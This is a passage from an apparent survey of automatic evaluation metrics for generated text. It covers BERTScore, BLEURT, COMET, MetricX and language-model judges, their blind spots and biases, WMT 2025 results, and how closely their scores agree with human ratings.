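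MoverScore and BLEURT don't appear in the paper's list of failures, but BLEURT still behaved oddly with repetition. An intact translation scored 0.716, one with ten repeats 0.666 and one with thirty repeats 0.689, so the score rose between ten and thirty repeats even though the text got worse. Reference-free COMET did badly on several tests. In one, a network replaced some words with others that fitted the sentence. "Greens and SPD blamed the State government for shared responsibility" became "Greens and others blamed the federal government for its failure", and the COMET score went up by 19%.

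He et al. suggest workarounds for most of these errors. Researchers can report BERTScore's precision and recall along with F1, or give recall more weight. They can check that a summary has a plausible length, that a translation is in the right language and that neither copies its source, and they can count repeated phrases separately. Older metrics can also expose a trick that works on a newer one, as when the self-praising summary scored only 0.126 on ROUGE-L against 0.286 for the real summary. These checks take little effort and are worth running, but each catches only errors that someone has already anticipated.

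A metric that passes the tests isn't necessarily a good one, either. BLEU passed every translation test in the study, yet it agrees less well with human ratings than the neural metrics that failed some of the tests.

### Scores that fall too little

He et al. counted any drop in score as a pass, and by that standard none of the metrics they list fails the test with negated sentences. But the size of the drop matters too. In *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022) damaged news articles and compared each damaged copy with the original, so an undamaged copy would get the top score. After negation, BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEU still averaged between 0.81 and 0.86, and BLEURT averaged 0.77. When they repeated the end of a sentence over and over, BERTScore fell to zero, as it should, but BLEURT settled at about 0.76.

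Is 0.81 too high for a negated text? Koch and colleagues can't say, because they collected no human ratings, and they warn that their negation tool was experimental and may have reversed only part of a long sentence. A more useful comparison is between the cost of an error and the cost of a harmless change. Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, made both kinds of change to radiologists' reports on spine scans. Rewording a report without changing the diagnosis lowered BERTScore by 6.6%. Adding or removing a "no", so that a herniated disc appeared or vanished, also lowered it by 6.6%. Moving the finding to the wrong vertebra lowered it by 5.3%. (One of their harmless rewordings turns a "disc bulge" into a "disc protrusion", which many radiologists would call a different finding, so the first figure may be a little too high.)

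A system that writes correct reports in different words from the radiologist's loses about as many points as one that copies the radiologist's phrasing but reverses the diagnosis.

To measure how a small but systematic error affects the score of a whole test set, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, took human captions for 5,000 images and changed every "woman" to "man". BERTScore fell from 0.551 to 0.549. "Woman" made up 0.54% of the words, so if a caption has about ten words, roughly one caption in twenty became wrong about the person in the picture. Someone comparing two captioning systems would ignore a difference of 0.002.

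The same experiments also show where BERTScore improves on BLEU. Deleting every "a" removed 16.7% of the words and cut BLEU from 19.95 to 9.20, while randomly deleting the same share of content words cut it only to 13.63. BERTScore fell further after the content-word deletions (to 0.413) than after the deletion of "a" (to 0.480), which fits the greater importance of content words to a reader.

### Scrambled word order

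Word order affects BERTScore only through the vectors. Its developers tested how much this matters on pairs of questions that share nearly all their words, like "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Some pairs mean the same thing and others don't. The developers scored every pair with BERTScore and computed the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

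BERTScore's AUC was 0.761 on ordinary question pairs and 0.685 on the scrambled ones, or 0.777 and 0.693 with idf weighting. BLEU dropped from 0.707 to 0.527 and METEOR, another word-matching metric, from 0.755 to 0.532. *BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT* presents this as evidence that the metric is robust, and it is more robust than the older metrics. But at 0.69, a false paraphrase still outscores a true one in about 31% of comparisons, which is closer to guessing than to a reliable test. The network probably does contain the information needed, since a BERT model trained on scrambled examples reached 0.831, but BERTScore loses much of it by matching each word with its closest counterpart.

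Word order matters in ordinary text whenever a sentence mentions two parties. If the hospital sued the supplier, a summary that says the supplier sued the hospital is wrong, even though it contains every word of the correct one.

### Tests on current metrics

Most of these experiments are several years old. Newer metrics do better on the whole, but they still have some gaps.

In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) planted errors in the reference instead of the candidate, because references are no longer reliably the best translations. In the detailed error annotations from WMT, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. A good metric should score a translation lower against a corrupted reference than against a clean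 one, and Kim and colleagues counted how often the score rose instead.

Most kinds of corruption seldom raised the score. Reversing a negation raised it in 5% of cases for BERTScore, 7% for xCOMET and 4% for MetricX-24. The last two are recent metrics trained on human ratings. They did worse when the reference was in the wrong language, with the score rising in 12% of cases for xCOMET and 14% for MetricX-24, probably because their multilingual networks treat a Spanish sentence and its German equivalent as nearly the same.

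The metrics did by far the worst on swapped names, where scores rose in 95% of cases for BERTScore, 27% for xCOMET and 23% for MetricX-24. In a ranking of nine translation systems, BERTScore reversed the order of five to seven of the 36 pairs.

The 95% is hard to believe as a measure of failure to detect wrong names. If the candidate has the right name and the reference now has a wrong one, a similarity score should fall slightly. Instead chrF, which counts shared character sequences, rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. Changing a few names can't cause that, but GPT-5.5 produced the altered references and may have reworded the rest of the sentence into something closer to a machine translation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors planted by a model may reflect that model's style. Until someone repeats the test with only the names changed, the result for names is weak evidence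 about any of these metrics.

Their test on naturally occurring errors is more convincing. For one English-to-German test set, WMT has two human translations of each segment, so the researchers could score one against the other. They kept 288 segments in which the scored translation had no errors. chrF's correlation with the human scores was 0.14 when the reference was also error-free and −0.16 when it was flawed. MetricX-24's correlation barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.24. xCOMET's fell from 0.32 to 0.25, but the correlation for a related metric that doesn't use the reference fell by the same amount, so the segments with flawed references were probably just harder to score.

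The same metric can also penalize an error heavily in one language and only slightly in another. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) tested COMET on Indian languages and found that harmless paraphrases barely changed the score, as they should. Negation lowered the score sharply in Tamil and Telugu but hardly at all in the other languages.

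Language models that act as judges also miss some errors. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions with known answers and wrote five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts altered. They then measured how closely the scores followed the amount of damage. For six open models that rated the whole answer, Kendall's $\tau$ between score and damage ran from −0.70 to −0.86, where −1 is perfect. Methods that split the answer into single claims and checked each one against the correct answer reached −0.94 to −0.96. The judges had at most 70 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, so the gap may be narrower for current models.

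BERTScore and BARTScore are still in use and have not improved. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) tested whether the two metrics could separate valid text from noise and found that, with some underlying models, they could do no better than random guessing. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) damaged summaries of financial reports by replacing, dropping and swapping words, and both metrics were 60% accurate on this test.

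### Good answers that look like errors

A metric can also lower the score of a text that has nothing wrong with it. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?*, where a hotel-booking system asked a customer to confirm that they didn't mind whether the hotel took dogs. The question got a BERTScore of 0.93 against a reference that differed only in its opening words ("Can I confirm that" instead of "Can I double check"). The same question got 0.665 against another correct reference, "You do not care whether they allow dogs?"

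BERTScore can rate human writing below a system's output. Caglayan and colleagues used datasets with several human texts per item and scored each human text, and a system's output, against the remaining human texts. On image captions, people got a BERTScore of 0.55 and the system 0.61. The system also scored higher on video captions in English and Chinese, and people scored higher only on translation, by 0.69 to 0.68. The study has no ratings to prove that the human captions were better. Still, a more likely explanation than better system captions is that people describe a picture in many ways, while a trained system produces the most typical description, which resembles everyone's caption a little.

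Caglayan and colleagues searched the training data for a single sentence to submit as the answer to every test item. For a test set of everyday conversations, they chose "Where do you want to go?", which got a BERTScore of 0.225, compared with 0.289 for one of the best dialogue systems of the time.

Sheng and colleagues also used a set of summaries with 11 references per article. They drew one reference at random for each article, computed the metrics' correlation with human ratings, and repeated this 5,000 times. The correlations varied widely, so a metric may look good or bad by chance in a study with a single reference per article.

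If comparison with references is least reliable in open-ended tasks, as Gehrmann and colleagues concluded, a reference-free metric should win there. The results are less tidy. These are Spearman correlations with human ratings of single texts, from Sheng and colleagues:

| Texts and quality | BARTScore, from the source | UniEval | BERTScore, with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (Newsroom), coherence | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
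| News summaries (SummEval), coherence | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Chat (USR-Persona), coherence | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Chat (USR-Topical), coherence | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Sentences from data (WebNLG), fluency | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

For summaries, metrics that check the output against the source article do much better than metrics that compare it with a reference. In chat, BARTScore without a reference is useless, and BERTScore with one does a little better. Sheng and colleagues suggest that a reference-free metric depends on what its network predicts will come next, and in an open conversation those predictions cover too few of the good replies. A single reference also covers few of them, but it is a real reply. In WebNLG, where the task is to put given facts into a sentence, outputs stay close to the references and comparing the two works fairly well.

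Providing a reference text also affects how well language-model judges agree with people, though not always in the same direction. *HoWToBench* (2026) had models rate long pieces of writing with and without a reference and compared the writing systems' average scores with human scores. With a plain prompt, removing the reference lowered Pearson's $r$ for DeepSeek from 0.69 to 0.59 and raised it for Gemini from 0.16 to 0.70. In tests on chatbots that answer questions about charts and data, *Lexara-RF* (2026) found that scoring with and without a reference mostly agreed with people equally well. Two annotators read the 36 answers on which the scores differed most and found that few contained true errors, while most were legitimate answers to a question that allowed several.

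Sheng and colleagues therefore advise having people rate 50 texts from each new task and trusting the metric if its Spearman correlation with their ratings exceeds 0.3. Testing first is sensible, but this threshold offers little protection, because with 50 texts a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.53.

### Are planted errors realistic?

Defenders of metrics can argue that real systems rarely make the errors that researchers plant, such as cutting off the last sentence of a summary or changing every woman in a set of captions to a man. If so, the blind spots may not matter much.

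There is good evidence that planted errors differ from real ones. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) sorted the factual errors in machine-written summaries by hand. Summarisers trained on one set of BBC articles erred mostly by inventing content. Those trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles made errors in only 14% of summaries, usually by squeezing two sentences into one. For example, two boys in hospital after a trip to the Virgin Islands became two boys in critical condition at the Virgin Islands. The standard planted errors, such as swapped names, numbers and pronouns, are quite different, and error detectors trained on them did poorly on the real ones. He et al. also concede that their planted errors cover real errors poorly.

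Real errors also change as systems improve. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine sets of annotated summaries and found that much of the recent progress in detecting factual errors was on summaries from older models. A metric that does well on current tests may therefore miss the errors that newer systems make.

This weakens the tests as forecasts of how a metric will do in practice, but it doesn't make the metrics reliable, because rare errors also have the least effect on an average. Suppose system A gets a name wrong in one output out of 50, system B does so in one out of 200, and each wrong name lowers the metric by 0.03. B's advantage in the average score is then 0.00045. If A's wording is slightly closer to the references, A can still get the higher average, and a newspaper that chose by score would pick the system that gets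 names wrong four times as often.

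## Metrics trained on human ratings, and language models as judges

BERTScore and BARTScore rely on networks trained on ordinary text, and that training did not make a stray "not" count for more than an unusual synonym. Trained metrics and language-model judges both add human opinions about quality. Developers of a trained metric fit a network to thousands of human ratings. Users of a language-model judge give a large language model written criteria and ask it for a score, usually without any ratings.

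### From ratings to a metric

A trained metric starts from a pretrained network like the one inside BERTScore and adds a small part that turns the network's vectors into a single number. The developers then adjust the network until that number comes close to the scores people gave the same texts.

BLEURT, released in 2020, has the simplest design of the well-known ones. It joins the reference and the candidate into one input and runs BERT over both together, so the vectors for the candidate's words already depend on the reference. One vector $\mathbf{v}$, taken from a marker at the start of the input, stands for the whole pair. The score is $\hat{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} + b$, where training sets $\mathbf{w}$, $b$ and the weights of BERT itself. The training minimises a regression loss, the average squared gap between the score and the human rating $y$ over $N$ rated texts:

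$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2.$$

Human ratings are few compared with the size of such a network, so BLEURT was first trained on sentence pairs generated automatically. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) describes how BLEURT's developers altered sentences to make these pairs: they masked words and let a network fill the gaps, translated sentences into another language and back, and dropped words. BLEURT learned to predict the scores that older metrics, including BLEU and BERTScore, give to these pairs, and then learned from human ratings.

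COMET is a metric for translation, and it also uses the source text. A multilingual network, XLM-RoBERTa, turns the source, the candidate and the reference separately into vectors $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{r}$. COMET then builds one long vector from them,

$$[\mathbf{c};\ \mathbf{r};\ \mathbf{c}\odot\mathbf{s};\ \mathbf{c}\odot\mathbf{r};\ |\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{s}|;\ |\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{r}|],$$

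where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and a small network turns this into a score. The products and differences make it easier to learn where the candidate departs from the source or the reference. The widely used 2022 version learned from WMT ratings of 2017 to 2019 and one further collection. Its reference-free sibling, COMETKiwi, works like BLEURT with the source in place of the reference.

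The first COMET paper also tried a ranking loss. Each training item then holds a better translation $c^+$ and a worse one $c^-$, and the loss is

$$\max(0,\ d(r,c^+) - d(r,c^-) + \varepsilon) + \max(0,\ d(s,c^+) - d(s,c^-) + \varepsilon),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors. It reaches zero once the better translation lies closer to both reference and source by at least the margin $\varepsilon$. A ranking loss only needs to know which translation people preferred, whereas a regression loss needs ratings that mean the same thing from one rater to the next.

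That requirement causes trouble because WMT has changed its rating method over the years. In direct assessment, raters score a translation out of 100. Under MQM (multidimensional quality metrics), annotators mark each error, with 1 point generally deducted for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors gets −7. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's 2025 metric, MetricX-25, was trained on both types of score. MetricX-25 is a regression model built on the 12-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 3. The first stage of training uses only direct-assessment scores, normalised so that strict and lenient raters become comparable. The second uses a mixture of MQM scores and direct-assessment scores rescaled to the MQM range of 0 to 25,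 with a label in the input showing which type of score to predict.

A metric trained with squared error can lower its loss by using any clue that predicts human ratings, even one unrelated to the quality of the particular text. If people usually give low ratings to translations into Maasai, the metric can reduce its loss by giving every Maasai translation a low score. Lavie and colleagues warn that trained metrics tend to follow the average quality of translations into a language like this, and that they do worse in domains missing from their training data.

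### The WMT results of 2025

WMT's 2025 evaluation task tested 48 metrics and judges on 16 language pairs, 14 of which had human reference translations. For each pair, the organisers had human ratings of output from around 20 translation systems.

The system-level measure was soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human ratings gives a value $p_h$ between 0 and 1, which is near 0 if the first system is clearly better and near 1 if it is clearly worse. The same test on the metric's scores gives $p_m$. The metric's accuracy is $1 - |p_h - p_m|$, averaged over all pairs. If $p_h = 0.01$ for a pair, the accuracy on that pair is 0.98 when $p_m = 0.03$ and 0.04 when $p_m = 0.97$. A metric that doesn't distinguish between any of the systems gets about 0.5.

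At the segment level, they counted how often a metric ranked two translations of the same source in the same order as people did, treating very small differences in the metric's scores as ties. The table shows averages over the 14 pairs with references. The entries that use a prompt are language-model judges. One of them, TASER-Ref, runs on OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Metric or judge | What it uses | System level | Segment level |
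|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompt, source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | prompt, source, reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | prompt, source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | prompt, source | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| chrF | character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | human ratings in training | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | human ratings in training, source, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
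| Sentinel-cand | human ratings in training, candidate only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | human ratings in training, source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Trained metrics had done well in recent years, but in 2025 language-model judges outperformed them at evaluating systems, and chrF, a metric from 2015, outperformed them at evaluating both systems and segments. The segment-level margins are small, though, with chrF ordering about 1.5 more pairs in a hundred correctly than COMET-22.

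The organisers deliberately included Sentinel-cand as a check on the other metrics. It scores a translation without access to the source or the reference, so its scores can reflect only how the translation reads. COMETKiwi-22 has access to the source, yet its scores agreed less with human ratings than Sentinel-cand's did. On single segments, the same was true of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.

Lavie and colleagues suggest that the trained metrics may have fallen back because the test changed. They had chosen source texts that are hard to translate, the segments were paragraph-length, and the languages and translation quality varied more than before. They call for further analysis to establish the cause. Much of the system-level gap closed when they left out translation systems that might have been tuned to a metric. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF stayed at 0.786.

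The test also included a new type of failure, in which some systems translated English into Serbian in the Latin script when the task asked for Cyrillic, or into standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. The organisers counted a translation as catastrophic if people scored it below 10 out of 100, and computed how well each metric could identify these translations, using the cut-off that worked best for that metric. For Serbian, a second human rater reached an F1 of 86%, Claude 4 reached 73%, MetricX-25 49% and COMET-22 42%. chrF, which had done well on the averages, reached 17%.

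Trained metrics did hold up better when the reference was bad. In three language pairs, human raters ranked the human reference only in the middle of the systems. The system-level scores of BLEU, chrF and BERTScore were about 0.15 lower in those pairs than in the pairs where the reference came first, while COMET-22's score was 0.04 lower.

Lavie and colleagues also worked out how large a metric lead must be before human ratings are likely to confirm it. For an 80% chance that human ratings would show a significant difference between two systems, the lead in COMET-22 had to be at least 0.017. A lead of 0.0041 was enough for an 80% chance that COMET-22's own scores would show one. The corresponding leads were 3.0 and 0.87 for BLEU, and 6.1 and 1.5 for GPT-4.1 on its 100-point scale. A COMET-22 lead can therefore be statistically significant at only a quarter of the size at which people would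 probably confirm it. The organisers offer these figures as a guide to reading scores and warn against using them in place of human evaluation.

### A language without ratings

The ratings used to train COMET and MetricX don't cover Esperanto, so it can be used to test whether what a metric learned from ratings carries over to a new language. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, de Gibert and de Gibert (2026) compared open translation systems between Esperanto and three other languages. They chose chrF++, a variant of chrF, as their main metric, partly because of the WMT results above, and then compared four metrics with human judgments.

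For Spanish and Esperanto, the researchers drew 100 sentences in each direction and had three systems translate them. An annotator saw the three translations of each sentence in random order and picked the best and the worst. The researchers dropped two sentences per direction because of ties, which left 98 sentences with three pairs of translations each, or 294 comparisons per direction. The table gives the share of these comparisons that each metric got right.

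| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 66.3% | 70.8% |
| COMET-22 | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| chrF++ | 55.8% | 67.2% |
| BLEU | 52.2% | 66.8% |

The trained metrics did best in both translation directions, ahead of the researchers' main metric. Into Esperanto, BLEU was barely better than chance. Out of Esperanto, COMET was ahead of chrF++ by only about 11 comparisons out of 294, and ahead of MetricX by one.

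The evidence is limited, since each direction had one annotator, who was also an author of the paper. The pretraining data for the metrics' underlying networks also included Esperanto text, and most Esperanto vocabulary comes from Romance languages, so the results could be quite different for an unrelated language with little text online.

The study still helps explain the WMT results. The Esperanto test used single sentences and open systems with no obvious tuning towards COMET, which suits trained metrics, while WMT had long, hard passages and some tuned systems. Eigler and colleagues tested seven metrics on translation, summaries and question answering, and found that chrF often matched or beat the trained ones. Neither type of metric seems to be better everywhere, so results on one set of texts are a poor reason to pick a metric for another.

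### Asking a language model for a score

Using a language model as a judge doesn't require training a new network. A program fills in a template with the instructions, the source, the candidate and sometimes a reference, sends it to the model, and extracts a number from the reply. For the WMT results above, the organisers sent the same template to twelve general-purpose models, without examples or fine-tuning.

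The template has to explain what the numbers mean. WMT's human raters, for instance, used a scale on which 0 is "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". The program also needs a rule for replies that contain no number or two numbers. Leaving those items out can bias the comparison if one system's texts lead to more such replies.

Scores parsed from a language model's output are coarse. A judge that gives 85 to most decent translations can't rank two that both got 85. This is one likely reason why GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were so much better at evaluating systems than segments, since ties between single segments matter little once hundreds of scores are averaged.

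G-Eval gets around this by using the model's probabilities. The model first works through the evaluation in steps. The program then reads off the probability $p(s)$ that the model assigns to each possible score $s$ and computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s} p(s)\, s.$$

Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5 the model gives one summary a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5. The score is $0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2$. Another summary gets 40% for a 3, 55% for a 4 and 5% for a 5, which makes 3.65. The most likely reply is 4 both times, so a program that only parsed the reply would call it a draw. (The method needs a model whose provider reveals these probabilities, and not all do.)

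GEMBA prompts a GPT model to score a translation out of 100. Its 2025 version uses a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and no reference translation. It had the highest system-level score of all entries, 0.764, on the two WMT language pairs that had no references. A variant, GEMBA-MQM, prompts the model to list the errors, as a human annotator would, and a program computes the score from the list.

WMT's 2026 evaluation task centres on this approach. WMT (2026) asks participants to mark each error and label it minor or major. The score starts at 100 and drops by 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of 0, so two major errors and one minor one give 77.5. A list of errors is more useful than a bare number because anyone who doubts the score can see which words lowered it. Four of the organisers' five planned baselines are general language models, including GPT-5.6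 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which are much newer than the judges in the 2025 table. The fifth, xCOMET, is the only trained metric.

One 2025 WMT entry, UvA-MT, followed BARTScore's approach: it calibrated Gemma 3 and scored each translation by the average probability of its tokens instead of asking the model for a rating. It reached 0.466 at the system level, below the score of about 0.5 that a metric would get by scoring all systems the same.

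### Order, length and house style

Judges can also compare two texts directly and pick the better one, which avoids the coarse scale, but the choice may depend on which text comes first. *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2024) showed that when ChatGPT, an early judge, compared answers, changing their order could make the weaker model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions.

Suppose two systems are equally good and a judge picks the first text 60% of the time. If system A always comes first, it wins about 120 of 200 comparisons, which makes it look clearly better. This is easy to correct by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the two results.

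Length is harder to deal with, because swapping the order of the texts doesn't change it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. Better models are evidently harder to fool with plain repetition, but they may still be swayed by length when the extra text adds a little content.

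Judges may also favour their own way of writing. The likelihood bias described earlier, in which a judge overrates probable sentences, would have much the same effect. This matters when a system being compared is the judge itself, a related model, or a model trained on the judge's output. UvA-MT is the clearest case, since the same model had entered the translation contest and so graded some of its own translations. Eigler and colleagues consider such circularity critical when the same model writes and judges the texts. Using a judge from another company helps, though models trained on similar text may share preferences.

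### Evaluators that a program writes

A language model judge needs criteria, and for a new product nobody may know yet which ones matter to its users. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for these criteria, starting from a description of the task and fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback, such as thumbs up or down.

AutoMetrics has a language model write 17 candidate judges. Ten rate a single criterion, five use a detailed rubric, one works from examples and one uses an automatically optimised prompt. AutoMetrics then searches these and a bank of 48 published metrics for the ones that suit the task. Each metric has a written description, so the search works like document search.

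Next comes a regression that weights the survivors. Let $X$ hold the normalised scores, with one row per text and one column per metric, and let $y$ hold the human feedback. The method, partial least squares, finds the weights

$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw,\, y)^2,$$

which is the combination of metrics that varies most closely with the feedback. Ordinary regression would struggle here, because there may be as many metrics as texts and many of them measure almost the same thing. AutoMetrics keeps the metrics with the largest weights, fits again, drops any generated judge that correlates negatively with the feedback, and writes a report on what remains.

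Ryan and colleagues compared it with a plain judge that used the original instructions for the human raters. With the open model Qwen3-32B behind both, Kendall's $\tau$ with human feedback was:

| Task | Plain judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions, accepted or not | 0.025 | 0.145 |
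| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics scores highest in every row, but its lead is small on the first two tasks, which already had published metrics. On code suggestions, the best published metric got 0.138, nearly as high as AutoMetrics. The results also depend on the model. With GPT-4o-mini instead of Qwen, AutoMetrics got −0.034 on travel plans, while the plain judge got 0.199. That dataset has only 72 items, so its scores vary widely between runs.

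The correlations are also low in absolute terms. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.38 means that the metric orders about 69 of every 100 pairs of texts as people would, and 0.145 means about 57. Fine-tuning a network to predict the ratings directly, as BLEURT does, mostly gave worse results, with $\tau$ between 0.04 and 0.22. When ratings are scarce, they seem to be better used for choosing and weighting judges than for training a metric.

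### How many researchers check their judges

The most thorough count of how researchers use language-model judges comes from Yang and colleagues, who collected 14,171 papers from the main programmes of four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three open language models classified each paper from its full text by whether it dealt with text generation and which evaluation methods it used (automatic metrics, language-model judges, human evaluation). A fourth model checked the combined answers. The researchers then dropped tasks such as programming, mathematics and classification, where a program can check the answer, and kept the 30 most common of the rest, which left 3,334 papers.

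Researchers checked the models' counts by labelling 110 papers by hand. The models' combined answers matched the hand labels on 95% of papers for language-model judges and 90% for human evaluation, about as often as two people matched each other (89% and 92%). Almost all the mistakes were false positives, so the true shares may be a little lower than the reported ones, although dropping the off-topic tasks removed many of these mistakes.

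Fewer than 1% of papers used a language model as a judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% of papers in 2020 to 43% in 2025, so judges are now more common. The data only partly support the idea that researchers are replacing people with judges. After adjusting for year, task and conference, papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. The drop in human evaluation was also modest, with the 2025 rate at 0.86 times the 2020 rate and a confidence interval that extends to 1.00. Translation papers were about half as likely as others to include human evaluation, and they rarely used judges before 2025.

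Yang and colleagues also checked whether papers that used a judge compared it with human evaluation. They report two figures, under 8% and 16%, which sound alarming but are hard to interpret without their denominators. Of the 3,334 papers, 679 used a judge, 433 used both a judge and human evaluation, and 254 compared the two.

| Out of | Papers | Share that compared judge and people |
|---|---|---|
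| all papers on text generation | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| papers with a judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| papers with a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |

The "under 8%" in the first row is a share of a total that includes more than 2,600 papers that didn't use a judge. The 16% is a share of all 2025 papers, 46% of which used a judge, so about a third of the papers that used a judge that year also checked it. Either way, about two thirds of the papers that rely on a judge don't show that it agrees with human raters. Of the 179 papers that used both human evaluation and a judge but didn't compare them, 76% had people and the judge rate at least one criterion in common, so most could have made the comparison.

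### Can judges replace the raters?

A language model used as a judge needs no training data and can apply any criterion that someone can put into words. In the 2025 WMT results, the best judges identified the better translation system more reliably than any metric trained on human ratings. Dialogue researchers have also used judges to assess safety, which human evaluations seldom covered.

Yang and colleagues collected agreement figures by hand from 70 papers. The median correlation between language model judges and people was moderately high on overall quality, but around 0.4 or lower on fluency and coherence, with a wide spread. Judges also failed to match people on whether a text was useful for its task. JUDGE-BENCH, a 2025 comparison of models with human ratings on 20 evaluation tasks, similarly found that judges matched people on some criteria and that agreement varied substantially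 from task to task.

A judge's fluency scores can correlate poorly with human ratings because the human ratings barely vary, even if the judge is good. If people give 95 of 100 texts full marks for fluency, the correlation depends on the other five and on noise, and a second group of people might not agree with the first much better than the judge does. Current systems nearly always write fluently, so this probably explains some of the collapse in correlation. This explanation applies less to usefulness, because fluent texts can still differ greatly in how useful they are.

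The alternative annotator test, proposed in 2025, leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining raters about as closely as the left-out rater did, with a small allowance because the model is cheaper. The model passes if it does this for at least half of the raters. Models failed the similar test by Omar and colleagues more often than they passed it. So a model can replace a human rater on some tasks, but finding out which ones requires human ratings.

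WMT's organisers, who have extensive experience with metrics, still use human evaluation for the final ranking of translation systems. In 2025 they published an automatic ranking first, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that it might favour systems that use a metric to choose among several drafts, and said that the more reliable human ranking would replace it.

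Eigler and colleagues tried to validate metrics without human ratings. They had a language model add errors to reference texts at six levels of severity, then compared the ranking of metrics on this test with the ranking based on human ratings. For questions and answers in Czech and Slovak, the two rankings correlated at 0.77 to 0.96. For summaries, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model and the prompt. For English-to-Czech translation, it was between 0.28 and 0.49, which they attributed to the translation systems all being good and therefore hard to rank.

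## How closely metric scores agree with human ratings

The papers that introduced BERTScore and BARTScore report correlations with human ratings that range from slightly below zero to 0.999. The correlation depends on the task, on which quality people rated, on whether it is computed over single texts or whole systems, and sometimes even on whether precision or recall is used.

### BERTScore on translations and captions

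Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the 2018 round of WMT, using the output of 149 translation systems in 14 language pairs. For the seven pairs with English as the target language, the table gives Kendall's $\tau$ for single translations and Pearson's $r$ for system averages.

| From | Systems | BERTScore F1, single texts ($\tau$) | BLEU, single texts ($\tau$) | BERTScore F1, systems ($r$) | BLEU, systems ($r$) |
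|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 5 | 0.404 | 0.233 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| German | 16 | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.999 | 0.971 |
| Estonian | 14 | 0.397 | 0.285 | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| Finnish | 9 | 0.296 | 0.154 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.353 | 0.228 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| Turkish | 5 | 0.292 | 0.145 | 0.499 | 0.657 |
| Chinese | 14 | 0.264 | 0.178 | 0.988 | 0.978 |

Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.264 means that the metric orders about 63 of every 100 pairs of translations as people do, and 0.550 means about 78. On single texts, BERTScore agrees with human ratings better than BLEU does in every row of the table. Over whole systems, six of BERTScore's seven correlations with human ratings are about 0.99, but BLEU's are only slightly lower.

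The Turkish row shows how little five systems can prove. On the same five, the correlation was 0.791 for BERTScore's precision, 0.054 for its recall and 0.826 for F1 with idf weighting. (The system-level figures are also absolute values, so a metric that ranked the systems backwards would look as good as one that ranked them correctly.)

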